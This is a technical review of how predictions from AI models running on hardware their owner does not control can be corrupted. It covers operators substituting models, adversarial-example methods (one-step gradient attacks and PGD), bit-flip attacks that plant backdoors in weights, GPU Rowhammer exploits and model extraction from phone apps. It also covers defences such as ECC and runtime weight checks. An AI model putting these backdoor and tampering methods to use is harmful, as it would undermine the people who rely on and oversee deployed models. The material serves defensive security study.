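# Reliable predictions from AI models that run on hardware their owner does not control

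## What changes when a model runs on someone else's machine

A trained AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, together with a procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. Inference means running the trained model on a new input to get a prediction. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can do it, and the hardware often belongs neither to the party that trained the model nor to the party that will act on the prediction. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, observe that users rarely run large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) themselves, because few organisations have the chips, data and engineers this takes. Smaller models, by contrast, are sent out to run on hospital servers, cars and phones. Either way, whoever relies on the prediction usually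 has to trust the machine operator's account of how it was produced.

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer and predicts the answer with the highest logit. A language model similarly scores every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary, picks one, usually with some randomness, and repeats. The inputs for which the two highest logits tie form the decision boundary, and an input that crosses it gets a different answer. To change a prediction, an attacker must either alter the logits enough that a different answer scores highest or replace the answer after the model has produced it.

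### Three parties and three settings

The model owner trained or chose the model and wants it to return the right predictions. The operator controls the machine that runs it. The client sends an input and relies on what comes back. One organisation can hold two of these roles. For example, a start-up that rents a GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI arithmetic, to run its own model is both model owner and client. Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021) draw nearly the same division in *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* and explain why different parties so often hold these roles. Cloud machines are often cheaper than in-house ones, and several parties may contribute to one model. Some computations also must run in a particular place, because a self-driving car cannot wait for a distant server and a hospital may forbid its data to leave the building.

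In the most familiar setting, renting, a model owner uploads weights to a cloud provider, or a client sends requests to a marketplace that passes them on to whichever provider offers the model. One such marketplace, OpenRouter, serves more than 5 million developers and routes traffic across over 300 models from more than 60 providers, according to Aubakirova and Midha (2025) in *State of AI*, a report from the venture firm a16z, which has invested in OpenRouter. Zhou and colleagues' analysis implies that a client who goes through a reseller has only the reseller's claim about which model answered. In decentralised networks, strangers supply the machines, and what a client has to trust differs considerably between networks. According to *HadAgent* (2026), Bittensor uses validators who score outputs, ultimately by subjective judgement, while Ritual's nodes can offer sealed hardware or cryptographic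 proofs instead.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes a decentralised network of this kind and explains that paid workers have a reason to pass off a smaller model as the one requested. It notes that Bitcoin can safely pay strangers for computation because the work is hard to do and easy to check, whereas checking an inference takes about as much computation as running it again.

When the model runs on a customer's own server, the customer is both operator and client. A hospital that runs a supplier's diagnostic model wants correct answers, so it has little reason to sabotage them. The supplier is the one at risk, because its weights sit on a machine it cannot inspect, where the hospital's administrators and anyone who breaks in can reach them.

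When a model runs on a phone or an embedded device, whoever holds the device has access to the model. That person may well want a wrong answer, for instance from a model that decides whether to unlock something. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* that physical or privileged software access is enough to copy the complete model from storage.

### A faithful run and a right answer

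A client wants both execution integrity and robustness, which are easy to confuse. Execution integrity means that the returned answer is what the agreed model computes on the given input. Robustness here means that the model's answer stays right even when somebody has chosen the input to fool it.

*CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) is an early paper on execution integrity for classifiers, which means confirming that the operator ran the network on the input and that nobody manipulated the output. It distinguishes "lazy" operators, who save effort by returning random values or an old answer to a different input, from "adversarial" ones, who run the network and then change the result.

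Language models need a looser definition, since an honest model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Zhou and colleagues therefore compare distributions. Let M\*(x) be the distribution of answers that the contracted model would give to request x, and S(x) the distribution that the service really gives. Integrity requires, for every request in the agreed workload,

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ δ,

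where D is a measure of distance fixed in the contract and δ leaves room for harmless numerical differences between machines. (They add a condition on billing: the charge must match the tokens the service really consumed.) A client who sees only individual answers cannot detect a violation, because almost any single answer is one that the right model might have given.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists ways a service may depart from what was agreed: it may run a smaller model at busy times, store weights with fewer bits, skip layers, shorten the context, use a cheaper hidden prompt, or return a cached answer to a similar request. Several of these changes leave the weights as promised, so an agreement that names only the model is not specific enough to check the service against.

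Neither property implies the other. An operator can run a fragile model exactly as specified and still return a wrong answer, and a robust model doesn't help a client whose operator has secretly replaced it. Robustness has received more research. Of the 120 studies of language-model services that Zhou and colleagues coded, 44.2% mainly concern whether users or planted text can make a model break its rules, while 13.3% mainly concern service integrity, availability or accountability. These shares describe only the papers Zhou and colleagues selected. The true imbalance is probably greater, because they sampled the larger topic but tried to cover the smaller ones completely.

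### How a small change to an input flips the answer

The standard test of robustness is the adversarial example. Write F(x) for the prediction on input x, and suppose it is correct. An adversarial example for x is an input x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and F(x′) ≠ F(x),

where ε is small enough that the right answer has not changed. The double bars stand for some measure of distance. A common choice is the largest change to any single input value, so that ε = 0.01 means that no pixel, say, moves by more than 0.01.

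It seems odd that changes this small could matter, and the simplest possible classifier shows why they do. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and answers "yes" if the total, w·x, is positive. Suppose there are 1,000 input values and the weights have an average absolute size of 0.1. To turn a "yes" into a "no", the attacker lowers every value whose weight is positive by 0.01 and raises every value whose weight is negative by 0.01. Each change now pushes the total down, by 0.001 on average, and a thousand of them add up:

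0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0.

If the classifier turns totals into probabilities with the standard logistic function, an input at +0.5 (a 62% chance of "yes") ends up at −0.5 (38%), and the answer flips from "yes" to "no". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically shifting the total by about 0.03 if every weight is exactly 0.1 in size.

The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The shift is εmn, where ε is the change to each input, m is the mean absolute weight and n is the number of inputs, so it can grow with n while ε stays fixed. They tested this on a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could move by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a visible change that still leaves the digit readable to a person. For GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier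 of the time, they show a picture whose label changed when each pixel moved by 0.007, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the straight-line distance from x to the boundary in the linear case as |w·x|/‖w‖, where w is the weight vector and w·x is the score. A small change to x is enough to cross the boundary when |w·x| is small compared with ‖w‖.

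A deep network has no single list of weights to follow, so the attacker uses the gradient, which gives, for each input value, how fast the model's error rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, which training already uses, finds the gradient with little computation. Goodfellow and colleagues change each input value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. For the linear classifier, this is identical to the attack above.

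The separate claim that deep networks fail *because* they are nearly linear has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured networks along these attack directions and found them more non-linear there than along random ones. The finding weakens the explanation but does not make the attack less effective. The thousand-input sum shows that many tiny changes can add up, but it deserves little weight as a theory of deep networks.

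### Where an attacker can intervene

A hostile input needs no access to the machine at all. Someone who does have access gets several more places to interfere.

Before an input reaches the model, software resizes the image or cuts the text into tokens, and tampering with that step alone can make the prediction wrong. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list a 2023 attack on this preprocessing with an 81.56% success rate across 320 apps built on ML Kit, Google's toolkit for models on phones.

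The stored weights are another target. They move from disk to the main processor's memory and then to the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, explain that if the main processor checks the weights' digital fingerprint before copying them to the GPU, a change made between the check and the copy goes undetected. A later bit flip, in which a single stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, also goes undetected.

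A compiler translates the model into instructions for a particular chip, with the help of libraries and drivers. Spoczynski and Melara note that current verification checks only the model file. A tampered compiler could change the calculation while the file still matched its fingerprint. The arithmetic can also run at lower precision than the contract specifies. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing proposal, gives the example of an operator who advertises 16-bit numbers but uses 8-bit ones. Fraud of this kind is harder to tell from a fault, because machines that run the model as agreed also round slightly differently from one another. Finally, the operator can overwrite the finished output.

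How many of these points an attacker can reach depends on who the attacker is.

| Attacker | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside user | Answers to their own requests, sometimes the logits | Their own inputs |
| Co-tenant on the same GPU | Their own data, plus timing traces of other tenants' requests | Their own workload; on vulnerable memory, possibly bits of another tenant's model |
| Cost-cutting operator | Weights, inputs and outputs | Any software step, including the choice of model, where this saves money |
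| Hostile operator with physical access | All of that, plus the electrical and timing behaviour of the chips | Any software step and the hardware itself, even at a loss |

The table assumes an ordinary machine, with no sealed hardware to keep the operator out.

A co-tenant can see less than the table might suggest. Many services keep recent work in a shared cache, so a request that begins the same way as another customer's comes back faster. By timing repeated requests, a co-tenant can confirm guesses about the other customer's prompt, which exposes text but does not change any prediction.

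Most work on execution integrity assumes that the attacker is an operator trying to cut costs. *IMMACULATE* assumes an operator who deviates to reduce costs or inflate the bill, and explicitly excludes attacks that make serving more expensive. Such an operator may also try to evade detection. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which proposes a way for clients to identify a model from its answers, distinguishes three kinds of operator: those who silently substitute another model, those who recognise known test questions and send them to the genuine model, and those who try to imitate the genuine model's answers in general. A test that catches the first kind may miss the other two.

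An operator may also swap models for reasons other than cost. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) considers one operator who replaces a safety-trained model with a variant that refuses fewer requests, and another who has a model trained only on licensed data audited but serves a better one trained on material the operator had no right to use. Neither substitute has to be cheaper to run, so auditors who assume the motive is saving money could start by looking for the wrong kind of substitute.

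Some researchers assume a much less hostile operator. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) treats the cloud as "honest-but-curious", meaning it may read what passes through but runs the computation faithfully, because detected tampering would destroy its customers' trust. This deterrent depends on detection, so if clients cannot spot a substitution from single answers, it is only as strong as the checking somebody actually does.

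### Why it matters who can read the weights

Keeping the weights secret helps keep predictions correct, because anyone who can read the weights can compute gradients and use them to find adversarial examples with little computation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or none and can at most send queries.

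Adversarial examples are a danger when an attacker can copy a model's weights from one device and use them to attack another. On a machine the attacker already controls, overwriting the output is easier. A phone's owner can extract the model, work out at leisure which inputs fool it, and present those inputs to the same model on someone else's device. Tsiatsikas and colleagues explain that mobile software makes this slightly harder, because it often compiles models into a form that cannot run backpropagation, so the attacker has to reconstruct the original model first.

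Keeping a model's weights secret gives only limited protection against adversarial examples. NIST reports that recent black-box methods can fool a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries, and that attackers can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model and transfer them. Secrecy therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't remove the weakness. Little of the research on defending on-device models addresses these attacks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 17 attack papers and 44 defence papers, and found that about a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks but none of the defence papers addressed them. Their search covered only work on phones and similar devices, so the count excludes general methods for hardening a model.

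### Four views on what to do

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would harden the model so that small changes to its inputs or weights do not change its answer. Others would require a proof of inference, a short piece of cryptographic evidence that the output came from the committed model and the given input. A third group would run the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip that isolates the model from the machine's operator and signs a statement of which software is running. A fourth would re-run a sample of the work elsewhere and compare the results, often enough to make cheating unprofitable.

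They also differ in whose cooperation they need. A model owner can harden a model without anyone else's agreement. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues assessed, a customer could adopt 20 alone. None of those 20 was a cryptographic or hardware mechanism, because the operator has to agree to be checked. Checking the work by re-running it requires the weights, the full input and the random choices made during the original run, and Song points out that the client of a closed commercial model never has them.

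## Changing a prediction by altering the model in memory

While a model runs, its weights are stored in the machine's memory as bits. If one of those bits changes, every later prediction can be wrong, even though the model's file on disk is exactly what its owner supplied. An operator has little reason to flip bits deliberately, because it can edit the weights directly or make up the answer. Bit flips matter mainly when the attacker is someone else, such as another customer on the same GPU or an untrusted program on the same machine. The client can then get wrong answers even if the operator is honest.

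### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Models usually store weights as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. In the 32-bit format, one bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent and 23 bits, called the mantissa, give the digits. An ordinary number has the value

± 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − 127).

The 32-bit format stores an exponent by adding 127 to it. A weight of 0.5 is 1.0 × 2^−1, so its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the first bit of that field flips, the field becomes 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. The standard 16-bit format has five exponent bits and adds 15 instead of 127, so the same flip changes the field from 14 (01110) to 30 (11110) and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. Many language models use bfloat16, a different 16-bit format that keeps all eight exponent bits, so the weight changes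 as much as it does in the 32-bit format.

The top exponent bit is 0 for every number between −2 and 2, a range that covers nearly all the weights of a typical trained network. For a typical weight between −1 and 1, flipping that bit multiplies the value by 65,536 in the standard 16-bit format and by 2^128 in the 32-bit one. Flipping other bits has far less effect. For example, flipping the last mantissa bit of a 16-bit weight changes it by at most about 0.1%.

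Many deployed models store their weights as 8-bit integers and use one scale factor for many weights. The top bit of each integer counts for −128, so flipping it changes 5 (00000101) to 5 − 128 = −123 (10000101). With a scale factor of 0.01, the weight goes from 0.05 to −1.23. This is a serious error, but flipping one bit of the integer can't change the weight by more than 128 times the scale factor, which is about the size of the largest weight the format can hold. An attacker therefore usually needs to flip several well-chosen bits.

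A single huge weight ruins the whole model because its effect spreads. Suppose a neuron multiplies an input of 0.2 by the damaged weight 32,768. This adds about 6,554 to a sum that is normally a few units in size. The next layer's results then depend almost entirely on this neuron's output, whatever the picture shows. By the last layer, the model may end up giving the same answer for practically every input. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.1% on ImageNet, a standard image test with 1,000 equally common classes.

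*Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) simulated flips of this kind. According to *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), it found that one flip in the top exponent bit can reduce accuracy by up to 99%, and that almost half of the weights are vulnerable. One reason the rest are not may be that many networks replace negative sums with zero, which removes a huge negative number at the next step, whereas a huge positive one remains.

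### Finding the bits that matter

Against a model with integer weights, an attacker has to choose more carefully, and gradients help here just as they do with inputs. For each weight w, the gradient ∂L/∂w gives how fast the model's error L rises as w rises. A bit flip changes w by a known amount Δw, so the error changes by roughly

ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂w) × Δw.

If the weight above, with the integer 5 and a scale factor of 0.01, has a gradient of −0.5, flipping its top bit gives Δw = −1.28 and raises the error by about 0.64. Flipping the lowest bit turns 5 into 4 and raises the error by only 0.005. If the gradient were +0.5, either flip would lower the error, so the attacker would choose a different bit.

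*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) searches for the most damaging bits to flip. It ranks the bits within each layer by gradient, tests the top candidates from each layer, keeps the flip that raises the error most, then recomputes the gradients and repeats. It has to test the candidates because the formula is accurate only for small changes. On ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 93 million bits of weights, 13 flips reduced ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while a hundred random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

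The gap between 13 chosen bit flips and 100 random ones is often cited to show how fragile networks are, but it also shows how much the attacker needs to know. Finding the 13 bits requires white-box access to the model and some sample data. The attacker must then flip exactly those bits in a real memory chip, where only certain weak cells will flip.

### Collapse, quiet damage, backdoors and chosen answers

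Users will quickly notice a model that scores 0.1%, but other attackers want the damage to stay hidden. *SilentStriker* (2025) searches for bit flips that lower a language model's accuracy on tasks while keeping its text fluent. It does this by suppressing the words that carry the right answer. Earlier attacks mostly made the model's text less probable overall, which tends to produce obvious gibberish. After a *SilentStriker* attack, a client gets plausible prose with more mistakes and may well blame the model itself.

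A backdoor is even harder to notice, because the model behaves normally unless its input contains a particular trigger. *OneFlip* (2025) plants one in an image classifier with 32-bit weights by flipping a single bit. The flip enlarges one weight in the last layer, which connects one neuron to the answer the attacker wants. Ordinary pictures rarely activate that neuron strongly, so the model's accuracy on them fell by only 0.06% on average. The attacker then designs a small pattern that does activate it strongly. When pictures contained this pattern, the model gave the attacker's answer 99.6% of the time on average, across four image datasets and several kinds of network.

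*TFL* (2026) applies a similar attack to language models, but without using a trigger pattern. It searches for bit flips that push the model towards chosen wrong answers to selected prompts, and penalises flips that disturb its answers to other prompts. A client who tested the model on general questions would probably see little wrong.

These last three aims all require the attacker to choose precisely which bits to flip, and the evidence for them is the weakest. Rakin and colleagues changed the bits in software, as *Terminal Brain Damage* did, and most accuracy figures in this line of work come from the same procedure. They show what would happen if an attacker could flip those bits. Whether an attacker can flip them depends on the memory, and nobody had shown any such flip on a GPU before 2025.

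### Real flips on graphics cards

Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows so often between refreshes that cells in neighbouring rows lose enough charge to change value. The program can do this without permission to access the neighbouring rows. Modern chips have a defence called target row refresh, which is designed to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but it can track only a limited number of rows and attackers have learnt to overload it.

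Researchers have studied Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. GPUHammer was the first such attack on a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues tested NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that uses GDDR6 graphics memory and that cloud companies also rent out. They found eight bits they could flip in the four memory banks they tried. The attacker was an ordinary user taking turns with the victim on a shared GPU.

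They used four of the eight flips against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, and the results were close to what the number formats predict. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit. Each cut ResNet-50's accuracy from about 80% to below 0.1% and left the other four models between 0.04% and 0.12%. The other two flips hit the mantissa and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The published figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each on a different, randomly chosen weight. Still, with one of the flips, it took only eight attempts on average to destroy more than 99% of a model's accuracy. The attacker did not need gradients. The attack did little against 32-bit weights, because none of the flips hit their top exponent bit.

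The attack also depended on favourable settings. The victim's software used a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, which helped the attacker place the weights on a weak cell, and error-correcting code (ECC) was off.

Three more attacks in the spring of 2026 targeted the GPU's page tables instead of the weights. A page table records which part of physical memory each program may use, and NVIDIA's GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as all users' data. Flipping a bit in the right entry can give a program access to memory that is not its own, and eventually to all of the GPU's memory. Two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, then took control of the host computer. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, and Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the takeover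 works only when it is switched off, as it often is by default. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* named the RTX A6000 and the RTX 3060, a consumer card, as the only GPUs known to be vulnerable at that point.

The third attack, GPUBreach, works even with the IOMMU on. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took full control of the A6000's memory, then exploited bugs in NVIDIA's driver to gain root (unrestricted) access to the host. They also used their control of the GPU to damage models in a new way. They changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, and left the weights alone, so no check of the weights would have detected the attack. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%.

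GPUBreach matters more for predictions than GPUHammer does, although its main result is about taking over computers. An attacker who can write anywhere in GPU memory no longer depends on where the weak cells are, and can make the precise changes that *OneFlip* or *TFL* require with ordinary writes. The attacker can also read the model's weights, which gives them white-box access. Lin and colleagues copied a language model's weights from GPU memory this way.

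*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which the same Toronto group published in August 2026, produces far more flips by concentrating memory accesses on the rows that cause them. With ECC off, the group counted between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four cards of NVIDIA's Ampere generation: the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The rate on the A5000 is close to that of the best attacks on ordinary computer memory. The table compares the five attacks on the one card on which all of them were tested. The counts come from each team's own tests with ECC off, so small differences between them mean little.

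| Attack | Flips per GB on the RTX A6000 | Settings it needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | ECC off, GPU shared with the victim | Image classifiers reduced to about 0.1% accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | ECC off, IOMMU off | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach | 45 | ECC off, shared CPU–GPU addressing on | Models altered through library code; control of the host with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | ECC off, IOMMU off | Control of the host |
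| GPUThor | 114,488 | Works with ECC on; most of its usable errors then need the IOMMU off | Crashes and control of the host |

Some reports of GPUThor overstate the evidence. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the attack gives root access on all four cards with error correction (ECC) enabled. Lin and colleagues tested the attack with ECC enabled on only one of them, the A6000. They rented the other three from a provider that did not let customers enable ECC. The bit flips found on those three cards with ECC off suggest that ECC would fail there too, probably sooner on the A5000.

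### What error correction still does

ECC stores a few extra check bits with each small block of data. In the usual scheme, any two valid patterns of data and check bits differ in at least four places. After one flip, the original is still the closest valid pattern, so the memory restores it. After two flips, the block may be halfway between valid patterns, and the memory can report an error but not fix it. After three flips, a wrong valid pattern may be just one bit away, in which case the memory flips that fourth bit and returns the corrupted data as correct.

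NVIDIA has not published its own scheme. Lin and colleagues inferred from the errors they provoked on the A6000 that the scheme protects blocks of 16 bytes and behaves in this way. In four memory banks with ECC on, they found 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one silent error from three flipped bits. The detected errors occurred about once per hour of hammering. Each detected error ended every program on the GPU and required a reset, which takes around 20 minutes on a cloud machine.

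For somebody who relies on the predictions, a crash is much better than a wrong answer, and in this test crashes outnumbered silent errors by 94 to 1. The crashes were still dangerous, because programs on the GPU kept running for up to 10 milliseconds after a detected error and could use the corrupted data. This was long enough to take over a host whose IOMMU was off. The one silent error gave root access even with the IOMMU on, and anyone with root access can change any model on the machine.

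ECC made the attack much slower. With ECC off, GPUThor took about a minute from start to root access on all four cards. With ECC on, finding usable bit flips on the A6000 took about four days, and the attack then took under two minutes. A co-tenant who rents a GPU by the hour may not get four days on the same card, but an untrusted program may have that long on a single-user workstation, which is the setting the ECC test assumed.

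The evidence on the earlier attacks is more favourable to ECC. Sims reported in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC could only slow GDDRHammer down. But Lin and colleagues reported that turning on ECC was enough to stop all four attacks before GPUThor, because the attacks produced too few flips for two or three to fall in the same block.

NVIDIA has changed its advice accordingly. In July 2025, after GPUHammer, it cited research in its security notice showing that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). According to OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres that passed the new guidance on to its members, NVIDIA's notice on GPUThor recommends turning on ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, reviewing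 who shares each GPU, and using data-centre cards where more assurance is necessary. A driver update alone does not fix the problem.

ECC is often off because it uses memory and slows the card. On cards with GDDR memory, it takes up 6.25% of the memory, and GPUHammer reports a slowdown of 3% to 10% on machine-learning tasks. GPUBreach reports that two cloud companies rented out such cards with ECC off by default. A model owner who wants ECC may therefore have to take the operator's word that it is on, or may be unable to get it at all, as with the three rented cards in the GPUThor tests.

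Operators can also use ECC to detect attacks, because a sudden rise in repaired errors is a sign that somebody is hammering the memory. This method can miss attacks, because a triple flip can look like an ordinary repair and, according to Lin and colleagues, the counter of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

A stronger error-correcting code would close part of the gap. Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues (2022), a team with several NVIDIA researchers, recommended two designs for GPU memory that replace the usual code without using more check bits. They expected the designs to need modest extra circuitry and probably not to reduce speed. Their recommendation came four years before GPUThor, which suggests that the need for extra memory was not the only obstacle to stronger codes.

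Other defences try to prevent the flips. Refresh management gives the memory extra time to restore neighbouring rows whenever a row has been heavily used. A stricter version counts the accesses to each row separately, so an attacker cannot overload the tracking with decoys. Both have to be built into the memory and the circuits that control it, so they do not help cards already in service. Sims notes that the GDDR6 standard includes refresh management, but that studies of ordinary processors found it unused even where the memory standard provides for it.

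### Does this reach data-centre GPUs?

Large language models mostly run on data-centre cards such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR. No published attack has flipped bits on one of these cards. Lin and colleagues tried GPUHammer on an A100 and found no bit flips. They also tried the much stronger GPUThor and found none on the HBM cards they tested, on cards with GDDR6X, or on newer cards with GDDR6.

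Bits in HBM can flip too. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests, run with special equipment instead of a GPU, in which an older generation of HBM flipped after about 20,000 accesses to a row. The A6000's memory needed about 12,300, so HBM seems somewhat harder to disturb. The A100 may also have a different built-in defence that the attacks did not get past. Its memory chips include their own error correction, which could hide single flips from anyone looking for them.

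In their paper on GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues read NVIDIA's notice as acknowledging that several generations of its GPUs may be affected, including the Hopper and Blackwell data-centre families. Newer data-centre cards can confine a memory error to the program that caused it, which protects other customers from crashes. This doesn't help against silent errors, since the card never detects them. The evidence so far supports NVIDIA's advice to prefer data-centre cards, but it comes from a small number of cards, and the best attack known became 150 times stronger on the same card within months.

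### Checking the weights while the model runs

ECC can miss some changes, so the software could also check the weights. Checking the model's hash, or fingerprint, only when it loads would miss any later flip, so the software has to keep checking while the model is in use.

Repeating the hash is simple but slow. A language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes. The A6000 can read about 768 gigabytes per second, so reading the weights once takes around 21 milliseconds. When the model serves a single user, it reads all its weights about once for every token it produces. A full check before each token would therefore roughly double the time per token, even if computing the hash took no time.

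Checking less often gives an attacker time to change the weights between checks. If the check runs every ten minutes, an attacker who flips a bit just after one can cause nearly ten minutes of wrong predictions. The check can also miss a change if it reads one copof the weights and the GPU computes with another. The surest remedy is to check the exact values the GPU uses, at the moment it uses them.

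Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) designed *RADAR* on this principle. It divides each layer's weights into groups, adds up each group and stores a two-bit signature of the sum. It recomputes the signatures during inference, as part of the normal calculation.

If a group's signature does not match, RADAR sets every weight in the group to zero, because losing a few weights does far less harm than keeping one that a flip has made huge. On ResNet-18, RADAR caught an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips chosen by gradient search and raised accuracy from below 1% back to above 69%. In a simulated system, it added less than 1% to the running time.

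The check adds little overhead because the signature is small. Two bits have only four possible values, so some changes will leave the signature the same, and an attacker who knows how the weights are grouped could look for bit flips that cancel out. A cryptographic hash makes such undetected changes impractical to find, but it needs much more arithmetic for every weight.

Both kinds of check also need a safe place to store the expected values and the checking program. An attacker with the access that GPUBreach provides could rewrite either one, or could damage the arithmetic library and leave the weights intact. Lin and colleagues recommend protecting the page tables with message authentication codes, which are checksums that nobody can forge without a secret key. These codes would stop attackers before they gained that access. If the operator is hostile, no check that runs on the operator's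 machine gives much assurance unless sealed hardware protects it.

### Faults in the chip itself

A faulty processor can also change a prediction while the model in memory stays intact. *Plundervolt* (Murdoch et al., 2020) showed that software with administrator rights could lower an Intel processor's voltage until some multiplications came out wrong, even inside the processor's sealed area. The stored data stayed correct, so ECC had nothing to repair. A manufacturer or supplier could also build a fault into the chip itself, known as a hardware trojan. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke and colleagues (2023) added one to a commercial AI accelerator design from Xilinx. When the circuit recognised a particular traffic-sign model, it replaced 30 of the model's weights (0.069%) on their way into the calculation. This planted a backdoor that a trigger in the picture could activate. The trojan enlarged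 the circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down. Hashing the weights in memory would not reveal it, because those weights never change. Finding it would require inspecting the chip or comparing its answers with those of different hardware, and the comparison would work only if one of the test pictures happened to contain the trigger.

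## First view: make the model itself withstand attack

Supporters of hardening assume that someone will eventually read any model that runs on a stranger's machine. An attacker could steal a phone that holds the model, or share a GPU with it and take over the GPU's memory. Leaked weights are worse than a leaked password because every copy of the model has the same weights, and the owner has to retrain the model to replace them. Supporters therefore argue that the owner should build a model whose predictions stay reliable even when an attacker has white-box access.

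Checks on the operator also don't protect against hostile inputs. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) gives an example from federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model and each holds a full copy. One participant copies the model from their own device's memory, works out which stickers would make it misread a road sign, and puts them on real signs. Cars that run the same model then misread the signs, although nobody has tampered with the cars.

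### From one gradient step to many

The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where L is the model's error, y is the right answer and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the error with respect to the input. The step works best if the gradient at x still points the right way at x′, and in a deep network it often doesn't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

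x⁽ⁱ⁾ = P( x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾, y)) ).

Here α is the size of one step, and P pulls back any input value that has moved more than ε from its starting value. Queyrut and colleagues used ε = 0.031, about 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale of an ordinary picture, and 20 steps of 0.00155, so a pixel that moves in the same direction every time reaches the limit exactly at the last step.

The extra steps make a large difference. Queyrut and colleagues ran both attacks on 1,000 pictures that each model had classified correctly, from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. A large convolutional network called BiT still classified 84.8% of them correctly after the one-step attack and none after PGD. For a large vision transformer, the figure fell from 57.2% to 1.2%. A model can thus look robust against a weak attack and have no robustness against a stronger one, so the results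 reported for any defence depend heavily on how strong an attack its testers used.

### Attacks that carry over from another model

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can compute the change on a similar model and hope that it transfers. The thousand-input classifier from the first section helps to explain why it often does. If every weight is 0.1 in size and ε is 0.01, an attacker who knows the sign of every weight shifts the total by 1.0. Now suppose the attacker has only a substitute, whose weights have the same sign as the target's for a share q of the inputs. The correct guesses push the total one way and the wrong guesses push it back, so the shift is

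εmn(2q − 1).

With q = 0.8, the shift is 0.6, which still turns a score of +0.5 into −0.1. With q = 0.5, the substitute has nothing in common with the target, so the changes cancel.

In practice, an attacker's substitute model can be very close to its target. App developers often fine-tune a public model, training it a little further on their own data, and an attacker can download the same public model. *Robustness of On-Device Models* (2021), by Huang and colleagues, matched models inside apps to their likely ancestors on TensorFlow Hub, a public library of models. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, the attacks in that paper succeeded more than three times as often as blind ones on all ten apps tested. *Smart App Attack* (2022) combined the fine-tuned model from the app with its public ancestor and reported success rates above 70% on real Android apps.

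### How easily models come off phones

More recent work suggests that taking the model is seldom the hardest part of an attack. In one study that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review, a team searched more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Searching the app packages worked for about half of all the models. Reading models out of memory or through side channels worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. *DeMistify* (2024) avoids much of the work of understanding an app's protections by finding the code that runs the model and writing scripts that call it. This worked for 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Encryption gave little protection, presumably because the app has to be able to decrypt its own model.

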